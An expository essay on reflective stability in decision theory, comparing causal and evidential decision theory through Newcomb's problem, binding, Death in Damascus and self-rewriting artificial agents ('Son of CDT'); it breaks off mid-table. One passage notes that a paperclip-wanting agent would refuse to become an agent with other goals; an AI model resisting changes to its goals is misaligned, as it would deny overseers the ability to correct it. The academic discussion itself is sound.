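# Reflective Stability as a Test of Decision Theories

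## What is the test, and what does it assume?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow from her options. Nearly all decision theorists agree that she should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Since about 1970, philosophers have disagreed over what "how likely" should mean in this rule, and they now defend rival theories. The two standard ones are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under EDT, she should choose the act with the highest expected utility given that she performs it, whether or not the act causes the outcome.

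The test of reflective stability applies a decision theory to the choice of which decision theory to use from now on. Roughly, the theory passes if it ranks itself as the best choice and fails if it ranks another theory higher. Most other arguments for one theory over another depend on whose recommendations look right in particular cases.

A theory can fail the test because a rule that picks the best act on every occasion may not be the best rule to have. An agent's way of choosing can affect how well she does before she chooses anything, because other people form expectations about her and act on them.

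### One formula, two theories

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the expected utility of an act *a* in a form that CDT and EDT share:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{w} cr(w : a)\cdot u(w)$$

Here *w* ranges over possible worlds, which are complete ways things might turn out; *u(w)* is how much the agent values *w*; and *cr* is her credence, or degree of belief. The placeholder *cr(w : a)* stands for the weight that *w* gets on the supposition that she does *a*. The two theories differ only in their definitions of this weight.

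EDT fills the slot with ordinary conditional probability, *cr(w | a)*, which is her credence that *w* obtains and she does *a*, divided by her credence that she does *a*. The resulting expected value measures how good the news would be if she learned she had done *a*. CDT fills the slot with her credence *imaged* on *a*. Imaging moves the probability of each world she thinks possible to the nearest world in which she does *a*. On the causal reading, the nearest world matches the original in everything her act does not influence.

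The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. This result is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it has no effect on that toss. The conditional probability of heads on the next toss is therefore higher, while the probability under a causal supposition is unchanged. In everyday choices, an act usually correlates only with the things it causes, so the two probabilities give the same answer. The theories can give different answers when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

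### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of that kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through a version with two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in B if she expected one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. The contents of B will not change now.

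| | B holds $1,000,000 | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that utility is just money. For EDT, the probability that B is full depends on which act the agent supposes herself to perform: 0.99 if she one-boxes, 0.01 if she two-boxes. So

$$EU(\text{one-box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{two-box}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

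and EDT recommends one-boxing by a huge margin. The predictor need not be anything like this good, incidentally. With these payoffs EDT favours one-boxing for any accuracy above 50.05%.

For CDT, the act has no influence on the box, so the probability *p* that B is full is the same whether the agent takes one box or both. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*p*. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so neither the agent's opinion about the box nor the predictor's record makes any difference to the comparison.

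Both camps agree that followers of EDT typically leave with a million dollars and followers of CDT with a thousand. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a reward for an irrational act does not make the act rational. Meacham finds this consistent but not very satisfying, since it is no surprise that CDT's recommendations count as rational by its own standard. The argument tends to stall there because each side judges the other by a standard the other rejects. Self-application avoids this problem, at least at first, because it uses only the standard of the theory being tested.

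### The same choice, made earlier

Suppose the agent learns on Monday that she will face the two boxes on Wednesday, and that the predictor will study her on Tuesday. On Monday someone offers her a device that will irrevocably make her take only box B. If she follows CDT, should she accept?

She should accept the device, because her acceptance comes before the forecast and influences it. If she accepts, the predictor will very probably foresee one-boxing and fill the box, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she declines, she knows she will take both boxes on Wednesday, and the predictor will foresee this with 99% reliability, so she can expect $11,000. These are the figures from the EDT calculation, but they now measure causal effects. By CDT's standard, the device is therefore worth the difference, $979,000, and she should pay any smaller fee to get it.

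On Wednesday, CDT recommends that she take both boxes if she declined the device. If she accepted it, she takes only box B and, as Yudkowsky (2010) remarks in *Timeless Decision Theory*, wishes she could have taken both. She wants money as much as she did on Monday and follows the same theory, but she can no longer influence the forecast. The debate about reflective stability starts from this reversal.

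Some cases that divide CDT from EDT give a follower of CDT no reason to bind herself in advance. Yudkowsky compares Newcomb's problem with a medical story about a gene that makes people fond of chewing gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die, against 99% of those who abstain; among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing therefore helps both groups, but it is bad news because it suggests that one has the gene. A follower of CDT chews, and she would not bind herself beforehand to abstain, because a promise would not rid her of a gene she has had since birth. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the philosophers who developed CDT, had held that cases of this sort share the structure of Newcomb's problem. But even by CDT's own reckoning, the cases differ in what an agent would want to arrange in advance.

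### Policies, binding and self-modification

On Monday the agent chooses how she will choose between the boxes, so her options are *policies* rather than single acts. A policy is a function that assigns an act to every situation an agent might face. Meacham calls this a comprehensive strategy and defines a situation as a set of credences, a set of utilities and a list of available acts. In each situation, the policy picks one act from the list. A policy therefore covers Newcomb's problem, what to order for lunch, and many situations that will never arise.

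The formula also applies to policies, with *a* standing for a policy and each world weighted on the supposition that the agent follows it. An act can have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice even though no policy that looked best beforehand includes it. Under CDT, two-boxing is such an act when policies are evaluated on the Monday before the prediction. Parts of a policy can matter even if the agent never has to carry them out, because a predictor may respond to what she *would* do in a situation that the predictor's own response then prevents.

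There are two ways to settle on a policy in advance. *Binding* is an act that irrevocably fixes an agent's later choices without changing her decision theory. It has to be an extra option because, as Meacham points out, willpower, the ability to make a plan and keep to it, isn't enough. An agent who always acts as her theory recommends can carry through only the plans her theory would have led her to follow anyway, so willpower gains her nothing. Meacham's formal account therefore adds one act for every policy at each point in a tree of future choices. That act leads straight to the outcome that following the policy would have produced, or to one that is the same in all relevant respects. An agent may also bind herself partially, fixing what she will do in some situations and leaving the rest open.

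*Self-modification* is replacing one's own decision procedure with another. Yudkowsky describes a causal agent whose rule is "choose the act with the best causal consequences." Before the prediction is made, she adds an exception to this rule, which is to take only box B in Newcomb's problem. In that problem she now acts as a bound agent does and gets the same money. But the bound agent still accepts a theory on which two-boxing would be better and cannot act on it, whereas the modified agent decides by a rule on which one-boxing is correct.

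The distinction between binding and self-modification affects what the reversal proves. A causal decision theorist can welcome binding without counting it against her theory. Self-modification looks more damaging, because the theory then recommends that the agent stop using it. Yet Yudkowsky's exception clause covers so little that it could fairly be described as a binding act written in code. The distinction is clearer when an agent cannot list in advance the situations she will meet, and needs a general rule to replace the one she gives up.

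### Where the question came from

Brian Skyrms, one of the founders of CDT, raised the question in 1982. In a passage that Meacham quotes, he called a sequence of decision problems a "world" and the choice of a decision theory for the whole sequence the "world decision problem". He noted that, for some worlds, a rule might recommend adopting a conflicting rule. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) began a separate debate about binding in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, published in *Mind* in 2004. Binding was already known to help people like Ulysses, who expect temptation to distort what they want. The paper described agents whose values never change and who always reason faultlessly, but who face an infinite series of offers. Each offer is worth accepting, but accepting them all is ruinous. The paper argued that such agents suffer because they cannot bind themselves, not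 because they are irrational. A third line of work came from writers interested in designing artificial agents, for whom choosing a decision procedure is a practical matter. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked the reader to imagine being a program with access to its own source code and to work out what that code should be in the first place. A year later, Yudkowsky called a decision algorithm "reflectively inconsistent" if its user wishes she had a different one.

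### What the test takes for granted

The test needs a theory general enough to evaluate policies or procedures, which was Skyrms's own proviso. The agent does not need to be able to rewrite herself. Yudkowsky counts a two-boxer as reflectively inconsistent if she thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and merely regrets not being a one-boxer. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* notes that every popular form of decision theory can assess merely hypothetical options, so there is no technical obstacle to evaluating a replacement she can't have.

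The test also assumes that the agent cares about outcomes. A causal decision theorist might be so proud of her clear thinking that no sum of money could tempt her to think differently. She would refuse the Monday device and keep her theory, but any theory could pass the test this way. Yudkowsky grants that she is reflectively consistent, but only trivially, because she has put an enormous utility on using one particular procedure.

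An agent may want a different policy for reasons unrelated to the merits of her theory. Meacham's example is an agent who now values the happiness of all sentient beings but expects to value only money one day. Whatever theory she follows, she would rather not leave her later self free to apply it. He therefore considers only agents who expect to revise their beliefs by conditionalisation (the standard rule for learning from evidence), to keep the same utilities, and almost never to stray from their theory. The Monday agent meets these conditions, so forgetfulness, changing tastes or weakness of will cannot explain her wish to be bound.

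Finally, some situations would make anyone want to change how they decide. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that reads an agent's thoughts and will kill her daughter unless she chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. A sensible person who could rewrite herself to choose that way would do so, but this hardly discredits considering consequences. He concludes that reflective inconsistency counts against a theory only if the problem that exposes it is *fair*, meaning, roughly, that payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do and not on the procedure by which she decides. Newcomb's problem seems fair in this sense, since the predictor pays anyone she expects to one-box, whatever their reason. Gibbard and Harper, who complain that the problem rewards irrationality, in effect deny that this is enough to make it fair.

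Even if the problem is fair and the agent is well-behaved, one step still needs an argument. CDT recommends becoming a one-boxer on Monday, but it does not follow without further premises that CDT is wrong about the choice on Wednesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal theorist's reply that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational, because the cultivating and the choosing are different acts with different effects. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. In their view, a theory that advises its followers to drop it at the first opportunity may deserve credit for exposing its own flaws, but it is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rationality.

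## How does endorsing oneself differ from other kinds of consistency?

In Skyrms's "world decision problem", an agent picks one decision theory for a whole sequence of choices, and the best theory depends on the sequence. Someone who will never meet a predictor may have no reason to give up CDT, but someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem next week does have a reason. Skyrms therefore called a rule self-recommending only "for certain worlds".

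Meacham makes this exact by replacing the world with a *perspective*, which is a pair made up of a credence function and a utility function. Take any theory X and any perspective, and there are two sets of policies to compare. One set, *F*, contains the policies that describe what a follower of X might actually do. It can have more than one member because X sometimes permits several acts. The other set, *B*, contains the policies that X ranks best from that perspective. X is *self-recommending* from the perspective when every policy its followers might carry out is among those it ranks best:

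$$F_X \subseteq B_X(cr, u)$$

So the same theory can pass from one perspective and fail from another. CDT fails on Monday, before the forecast, because it ranks one-boxing policies above the two-boxing policy its followers will carry out. It passes on Wednesday, after the forecast has been made and when no further predictors are expected, because it then ranks two-boxing highest.

### Failures that do not count

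Meacham thinks a good theory should be self-recommending from a wide variety of perspectives, but he excludes three kinds of perspective from which any sensible theory might fail to be self-recommending.

In the first kind, the agent expects her later credences to be faulty. Suppose she knows that a fair coin landed heads, and also knows that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. The bet costs $6 and pays $10 on heads. Her credence in heads will by then be back at one half, so she will value the bet at 0.5 × $10 − $6, or −$1, and turn it down. But she now knows that a policy of always betting on heads would earn her $4, so she ranks that policy above the one she will follow, whether she uses CDT or EDT. This conflict results from her forgetting, not from a fault in either theory.

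The second kind is the agent who expects her values to change, like the lover of all sentient beings who will one day care only about money. The third is the agent who expects to lapse. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes there. Suppose an evening at the bar without drinking has a utility of 10, an evening at home 5, and an evening of drinking −50. If she thinks there is a 50% chance she will drink at the bar, going has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50), or −20, so she should stay at home. But the policy "go, and don't drink" has an expected utility of 10, because we evaluate a policy by supposing that the agent follows it. Only the expected utility of going includes the risk of a lapse, so the two values differ under any decision theory.

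Meacham argues that even with these three kinds set aside, both CDT and EDT still fail from some perspectives. Only these remaining failures might count against the theories.

### Keeping to a plan

*Dynamic consistency* is an older idea, and it concerns acts and plans. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, she still prefers the act that she earlier preferred to plan for that situation. Yudkowsky traces the notion to the economist Robert Strotz, who wrote in 1955, and illustrates its failure with a pattern of preferences that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Consider four gambles:

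| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2,500 | 33/34 |
| B | $2,400 | certain |
| C | $2,500 | 33/100 |
| D | $2,400 | 34/100 |

Many people prefer B to A, because B is safe, and also prefer C to D, because the chances look nearly equal and C's prize is bigger. But C is a 34% chance of playing A, and D is a 34% chance of playing B.

Yudkowsky describes a game in which this loses the player money. At noon someone will roll a hundred-sided die, and the game ends with no prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, the player gets gamble A if a switch is set to X at 12:05, and gamble B if it is set to Y. The switch starts at Y. Before noon the player faces a choice between C and D, so she pays a penny to move the switch to X. If the game survives the roll, she faces a choice between A and B, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to Y, which leaves her two cents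 poorer with the switch where it started.

An expected utility maximiser cannot fall into this trap. For her,

$$EU(C) = 0.34\,EU(A) + 0.66\,u(\$0), \qquad EU(D) = 0.34\,EU(B) + 0.66\,u(\$0)$$

so she prefers C to D exactly when she prefers A to B.

People whose preferences reverse can cope in two ways, neither of which a dynamically consistent agent needs. A *sophisticated* chooser, in the terms Yudkowsky takes from Peter Hammond and others, foresees the reversal and plans around it, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. This usually means giving something up. A *resolute* chooser, whom the philosopher Edward McClennen preferred, carries out her plan anyway.

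On the definition just given, a follower of CDT is dynamically inconsistent in Newcomb's problem, since she would plan on Monday to take one box and prefers on Wednesday to take both. Causal decision theorists can reasonably object that this is nothing like the Allais case, because her tastes never reverse. On both days she would rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000. She faces two decisions with different consequences, since a commitment on Monday influences the forecast and a decision on Wednesday doesn't.

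Yudkowsky answers that the difference should count only if it affects what the agent receives. He calls a problem *time-invariant* if the outcome of an act doesn't depend on when the agent decided on it. Newcomb's problem qualifies, because the predictor foresees spontaneous one-boxers as easily as committed ones. He argues that paying to decide early in such a problem is a sign of dynamic inconsistency.

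Yudkowsky supports this with a case in which EDT has the same difficulty. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One secretly disposes them towards chocolate ice cream and brings a million dollars, while the other disposes them towards vanilla and brings nothing. Eating vanilla earns a further thousand. A follower of EDT who chooses after the drink will eat chocolate, because that is good news about which soda she drank. Before the drink she would rather commit to vanilla, because a commitment made before the sodas are assigned carries no news about which one she will get. She could protest that the early and late decisions differ in news value, just as the causal theorist protests that hers differ in causal effect. Yudkowsky thinks we must accept both excuses or neither. That seems fair, but it leaves open whether to accept them. A causal theorist may reply, as she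 believed all along, that causal effects matter to choice and news value doesn't. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not yet made the case for judging by outcomes alone.

### Approving one's successor

The dispute matters less when the question is about procedures rather than acts. Yudkowsky argues that a dynamically inconsistent agent is always reflectively inconsistent too, because if she wishes her future algorithm would make a different decision, she wishes she had a different algorithm. Even a causal theorist who denies that her preferences reverse in Newcomb's problem can hardly deny that on Monday she would rather have a rule of taking one box.

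The converse does not hold. In Yudkowsky's counterexample, a superintelligence kills an agent's daughter unless the agent uses alphabetical order to choose between two boxes. Suppose box A holds $1,000, box B holds $2,000, and the agent still decides by consequences. Her daughter then dies whichever box she takes, so she prefers B, both beforehand and when she chooses. Her ranking of acts never changes, yet she would much rather have a different decision procedure. The same case separates reflective consistency from self-recommendation. A policy lists acts but not the reasoning that produces them, so changing her policy alone would not save her daughter. Her theory can therefore rank its own policy best and still rank another procedure above its own.

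For theories that tell an agent to maximise, approving a successor is nearly the same as ranking it among the best. For other agents the two differ, so the definitions below use approval. An agent free to choose its successor is *reflectively consistent* if it approves at least one that decides by its own theory, and *reflectively stable* if it approves only successors that do.

A satisficer has the weaker property without the stronger one. It has a threshold, say 10, and either does nothing or takes some act whose expected utility exceeds 10. Suppose that building another satisficer like itself has an expected utility of 12 and building a maximiser has an expected utility of 30. Both exceed the threshold, so it may build either. It accepts a successor of its own kind, but its rule also allows it to stop being a satisficer. A follower of CDT who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor lacks even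 the weaker property, because every successor she approves decides by some other theory.

Strict stability is hard to achieve. A maximiser who cares only about outcomes has no reason to reject a rival rule that matches hers everywhere except in one situation she is certain never to face, because the two rules have the same expected utility. A lookup table that reproduced all her choices would also tie with her rule, if running it used no resources. So such an agent can be stable only if we count rules as the same when they agree wherever their choices affect expected utility. An agent's goal, however, can be reflectively stable even if its way of choosing is not. For example, an agent that wants only to make paperclips will ordinarily refuse to become one that wants something else, because such a successor would make fewer paperclips.

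All of this is less precise than Meacham's definition. Yudkowsky remarked in 2010 that he had never seen a formal framework for computing the expected utility of abstract decision algorithms. The only way to show that an agent is reflectively inconsistent is to take a particular problem and work out what each algorithm would do and what outcome it would get.

### Advice that shifts as one leans

Philosophers also call a decision theory "unstable" for a reason unrelated to choosing a successor. The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he had been surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

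To make this a decision problem, suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago on the basis of very reliable predictions. He will die if the book names the city he is in, and live if it names the other. Let the predictions be 90% reliable for either city, let life be worth 1 and death 0, and let *p* be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book says Aleppo is then 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). Going to Aleppo saves him if the book says Damascus, and staying saves him if it says Aleppo, so by CDT's reckoning

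$$U(\text{Aleppo}) = 0.9 - 0.8p, \qquad U(\text{Damascus}) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

If he expects to stay in Damascus and puts the probability *p* of leaving for Aleppo at 0.2, Aleppo is worth 0.74 and Damascus 0.26, which gives him a reason to leave. But as he decides to leave, *p* rises, and at 0.8 the two values are reversed. CDT therefore recommends whichever city he thinks he is less likely to choose.

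Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, follows the man's deliberation over time. Each assessment changes what he expects to do and therefore what he believes about the book, which changes the next assessment. If he always shifts his credence towards whichever act currently looks better, then under plausible assumptions he ends up at *p* = 0.5, where both cities are worth 0.5 and he has no reason to shift again. If the journey makes Aleppo worth 0.1 less, the two cities are equally good at *p* = 0.4375 instead.

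Richard Jeffrey introduced a concept into EDT, *ratifiability*, that describes what goes wrong. An act is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has settled on it, no alternative has a higher expected utility. Supposing he has settled on Aleppo, the man values Aleppo at 0.1 and Damascus at 0.9, so Aleppo is not ratifiable, and neither is Damascus. Decision instability, as Meacham defines it, amounts to having no ratifiable act available.

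Tossing a fair coin to choose the city would be ratifiable if Death could not predict the toss. Once the man had decided to toss the coin, he would think each city equally likely to be in the book, so no option would look better than the coin. But Meacham objects that this replaces the problem with an easier one, since a man with an unpredictable coin survives half the time and a man without one almost never does. Paul Weirich, another decision theorist, ruled out this solution by supposing that Death would know if the man randomised and would hunt him down wherever he was.

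Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT gives bad advice in unstable cases of this kind, which may be a reason to count instability against the theory. In one of them, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and doubts that she will pull the trigger, but she knows that a certain brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and that most people who shoot have it. If she starts out 80% confident that a shot would hit, the expected value of shooting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so CDT favours it. Egan thinks shooting is irrational because a person who shoots should expect to miss.

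Armendt replies that whether CDT recommends shooting depends on what Mary believes at the time. As she leans towards shooting, she grows more confident that she has the lesion. If her confidence in a hit drops to 30%, shooting is worth −4, and CDT recommends refraining. On this view, Egan's intuition comes from deliberating for one step and then stopping. Another step would favour shooting again, since a person who refrains probably lacks the lesion. Armendt holds that CDT gives the right advice at every moment for the agent's beliefs at that moment, and that changing the advice in response to new information is not a fault.

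Other defenders of CDT require more of a rational agent. According to James Joyce, she must take account of any relevant information that is free, and her own deliberation keeps supplying it until she reaches the balance point, so only the verdict there should guide her. Frank Arntzenius required a rational person to be at the balance point from the start. Armendt thinks CDT can do without either requirement, and points out that when further thinking has drawbacks, it can be rational to act before reaching that point. In practice the three agree that the options are tied at the balance point and the man should just pick one.

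Gallow objects in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that CDT may permit an act and then withdraw the permission as soon as the agent uses it, which is no real permission. Gallow calls a theory stable if it can rank the options using only the value of each act in each state of the world and the probability of each state given each act, without the agent's opinion about what she will do. EDT and several revised versions of CDT are stable in this sense. One simple revised version counts an act as rational if some balance point gives it a positive probability.

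But Gallow goes on to prove that this sort of stability conflicts with the Sure Thing Principle, given two modest conditions. Suppose someone offers a bet that will be called off if the world ends tonight, and taking the bet has no effect on whether it does. The commonsense approach is to ignore that possibility and ask whether the bet is a good one if the world survives. The Sure Thing Principle generalizes this approach. If two acts are equally rational on the supposition that some event beyond one's influence doesn't occur, they should be compared on the supposition that it does. No stable theory can satisfy this principle while also rejecting any option whose best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of any alternative, and letting a risk-neutral agent treat an expected sum of money like a guaranteed one. Orthodox CDT keeps the principle and gives up stability.

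None of this settles whether CDT endorses itself, because an agent may want to keep a theory whose advice shifts or replace one whose advice is steady. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice is steady, since two-boxing is ratifiable and the agent has less reason to hesitate the more confident she is that she will take both boxes. Yet on Monday she would replace her theory. In the original Damascus problem, the advice shifts, but if the man could choose a procedure before Death wrote the book, and could not randomise, every procedure would give him the same 10% chance of living, so he would gain nothing by giving up CDT.

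Both problems occur when the case includes the travel cost. Before Death writes the book, a rule of always staying in Damascus is worth 0.1 and a rule of always going to Aleppo is worth nothing. An agent who follows CDT and is at the balance point regards the cities as tied, so he may pick Aleppo. If Death can also foresee how the agent breaks ties, the agent would do better with the rule of staying in Damascus, according to CDT's own evaluation before Death writes the book.

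### Why the properties usually hold together

In most decisions, which involve no predictors, an expected utility maximiser passes nearly all these tests. An example shows why. A woman will hear a weather forecast tomorrow and then decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it lowers her utility by 2 units, and getting soaked lowers it by 10. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the forecast will be for rain. It rains after 80% of rain forecasts and 10% of dry ones.

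If tomorrow's forecast is for rain, going without the umbrella will be worth −8 and carrying it −2, so she will carry it. If the forecast is dry, the figures will be −1 and −2, and she will leave it at home. Today she can rank all four of her possible plans:

| Plan | Expected utility today |
|---|---|
| Carry it only if the forecast is for rain | 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × (−1) = −1.4 |
| Always carry it | −2 |
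| Never carry it | 0.4 × (−8) + 0.6 × (−1) = −3.8 |
| Carry it only if the forecast is dry | 0.4 × (−8) + 0.6 × (−2) = −4.4 |

The best plan today is the one she will follow tomorrow anyway. This is no accident of the numbers. Take an agent who faces a finite series of choices, and consider the last one. Let *n* range over the situations in which she might make it. The expected utility of a plan *s*, judged from the start, is

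$$EU(s) = \sum_{n} P(n)\cdot EU(s_n \mid n)$$

where *P(n)* is the chance of ending up in situation *n* and *s_n* is the act the plan assigns there. Suppose we hold the earlier parts of the plan fixed and change only the last act. Without predictors, this makes no difference to *P(n)*, because nothing that happens before the last choice depends on what she would do in it. And the agent at the start values each last act, given *n*, exactly as she will value it when she gets there. Her later credences will be her present ones conditionalised on reaching *n*, her utilities will be the same, and the plan has no effects apart from those of the acts it contains. So the act that will look best in each situation is also the one that makes the largest contribution to the sum today.

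We can now replace each last choice with the value of its best act. That leaves a problem with one choice fewer, and since the series is finite, we can repeat the step until we reach the first choice. This method, *backward induction*, shows that maximising expected utility at every step is among the best policies as judged from the start. The agent is therefore self-recommending and dynamically consistent. She is also reflectively consistent if nobody rewards or punishes procedures as such and thinking uses no resources. All this holds for both CDT and EDT, provided that her acts are evidence only about what they cause. Leaning towards an act then changes her beliefs only about what the act causes, so her advice stays the same.

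Each condition is needed. If the agent forgets things or her tastes change, her present and future valuations no longer match, and if she expects a lapse, she cannot assume that she will choose the act that looks best. With an infinite series of choices, as when Eve accepts piece after piece of Satan's apple, there may be no last choice to start from. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's plan on Monday affects the contents of the box but her act on Wednesday will not, so she values the plan and the act differently. Other predictors decide which situation an agent will meet by working out what she would do in it, and then even *P(n)* depends on the last act. The Allais player fails even without a predictor, because she does not maximise expected utility.

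In the following table, "steady advice" means that the theory's recommendation does not change as the agent leans towards an act, and a dash means that the description of the case does not specify whether the property holds.

| Case | Self-recommending | Dynamically consistent | Reflectively consistent | Reflectively stable | Steady advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximiser with the umbrella | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if equivalent rules count as one | Yes |
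| Allais player at the switch | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| CDT in Newcomb's problem, before the forecast | No | No, though causal theorists dispute it | No | No | Yes |
| Expected utility maximiser facing the alphabetical boxes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Satisficer choosing a successor | — | — | Yes | No | — |
| CDT in Damascus, before Death writes the book | Yes | Yes, at the balance point | Yes | No, since other rules tie | No |
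| The same, with a cost of travel | No | No | No | No | No |

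## What would a causal decision theorist turn itself into?

A CDT agent that expects to meet a predictor would rather decide by some other rule. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a paper on how an ideal artificial agent should choose, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) found that the agent would pick a rule odder than the obvious candidates, which are theories such as EDT on which one-boxing is correct.

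### Before and after the copying

Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Here an artificial agent plays against an exact copy of itself. These are its own payoffs, and the copy faces the same table:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

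The two players are deterministic and identical, so they will make the same choice, but neither choice causes the other. If *p* is the agent's credence that the copy will cooperate, the expected value under CDT is 2*p* for cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, for defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so both players defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

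Soares and Fallenstein then give the agent two chances to rewrite its decision procedure. The first comes at time *t* = 1. At *t* = 2 someone copies the agent. At *t* = 3 the agent and the copy can each rewrite themselves, and at *t* = 4 they play.

At *t* = 1 the copy does not exist yet, and it will have whatever procedure the agent has when the copying takes place. If the agent keeps CDT, both will defect and the agent will get 1. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2. The rewrite causes the improvement, so CDT recommends it. The agent can't do better by arranging to defect while the copy cooperates, because both will run the same procedure on the same information.

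Now suppose the agent passes up the first chance. At *t* = 3 the copy exists, and nothing the agent does to its own code will affect the copy's code. If *q* is the agent's credence that the copy will turn itself into a cooperator, rewriting itself is worth 2*q* and leaving its code alone is worth 2*q* + 1. The copy makes the same calculation, so neither rewrites itself and each gets 1.

This reasoning would be right for a programmer who could modify only one of the two machines after the copying, because making that machine cooperate would not change the other. The agent's case is different because its copy will reach the same conclusion it does. But the agent's conclusion doesn't cause the copy's, so CDT gives that link no weight.

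The copy need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate even with an opponent who makes the same choice only 90% of the time. At that rate, a cooperator can expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and a defector 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so CDT still recommends the rewrite at *t* = 1. With these payoffs, it does so whenever the two players match more than 75% of the time.

### A standard that moves

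As in Newcomb's problem, the agent's preferences stay the same and only what it can causally influence changes. Soares and Fallenstein use the term *optimization target* for a set of preferences combined with a way of working out what would happen if the agent took each possible action. In their account, CDT's target changes over time because CDT recalculates at each moment what the agent can still influence. The agent can influence the copy's play at *t* = 1 but not at *t* = 3.

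An agent that foresees the drift has a reason to stop it. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that the philosopher Simon Burgess explained in 2004 why CDT recommends paying for the chance to commit in advance. Burgess did not conclude that anything was wrong with CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares list him, along with Joyce, among the causal theorists who accept that a rational agent's earlier and later preferences can conflict in this way.

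The commitment has to be hard to undo. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a wiki article that Yudkowsky edited with others, describes a CDT follower who is expecting Newcomb's predictor. She pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot her if she takes both boxes. Once the predictor has left, she would pay another $100 to send the assistant away if the chance came up unexpectedly. She would do this even if she believed the predictor had foreseen it and left box B empty, because she could then at least collect the $1,000 in box A.

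A rewrite can fail in the same way. If it adds a rule about cooperating but the agent still uses CDT to decide whether to keep the rule, the agent will delete the rule at *t* = 3. So the replacement has to keep using the standard the agent had when it chose the replacement.

This leads to Soares and Fallenstein's general result. If an agent follows CDT and can adopt any procedure it likes at time *t*, it will choose one that optimises for ever after by the causal counterfactuals drawn at *t*. In Meacham's notation, the successor carries out a policy *s* that maximises

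$$EU_t(s) = \sum_{w} cr_t(w : s)\cdot u(w)$$

The subscript shows that the causal weights are the ones the agent assigns at *t*. The successor uses these weights at every later choice, whereas an agent that keeps CDT replaces them each time with new ones based on its new credences and its new position in the causal order.

Writers on the subject call the successor *Son of CDT*. It can still learn from experience, because its policy covers every sequence of evidence it might encounter. In the umbrella example, it would act as CDT recommends. The two procedures differ only when predictors or copies are involved.

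### Two predictors in one evening

Arbital's introduction illustrates the split with predictors who read an agent's code at different times. Suppose a CDT agent gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7 p.m. At 9 p.m. it will play Newcomb's problem twice, each time with a different predictor and pair of boxes. One predictor copied its code at 6 p.m., and the other will copy it at 8 p.m. Each predicts with 99% accuracy what the agent will do at 9 p.m. The 6 p.m. predictor knows about the rewrite and works out the new code from the old.

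By CDT's reckoning at 7 p.m., the rewrite has no effect on what the 6 p.m. predictor forecasts. Let *p* be the agent's credence that she fills her box B. The rewrite does affect the 8 p.m. predictor, who will read its result. Against her, a rule of one-boxing is worth $990,000 and a rule of two-boxing $11,000, as in the Monday calculation. The agent can therefore rank four rules:

| Rule | Expected dollars, as CDT reckons them at 7 p.m. |
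|---|---|
| One box from the 6 p.m. predictor, one from the 8 p.m. predictor | 1,000,000*p* + 990,000 |
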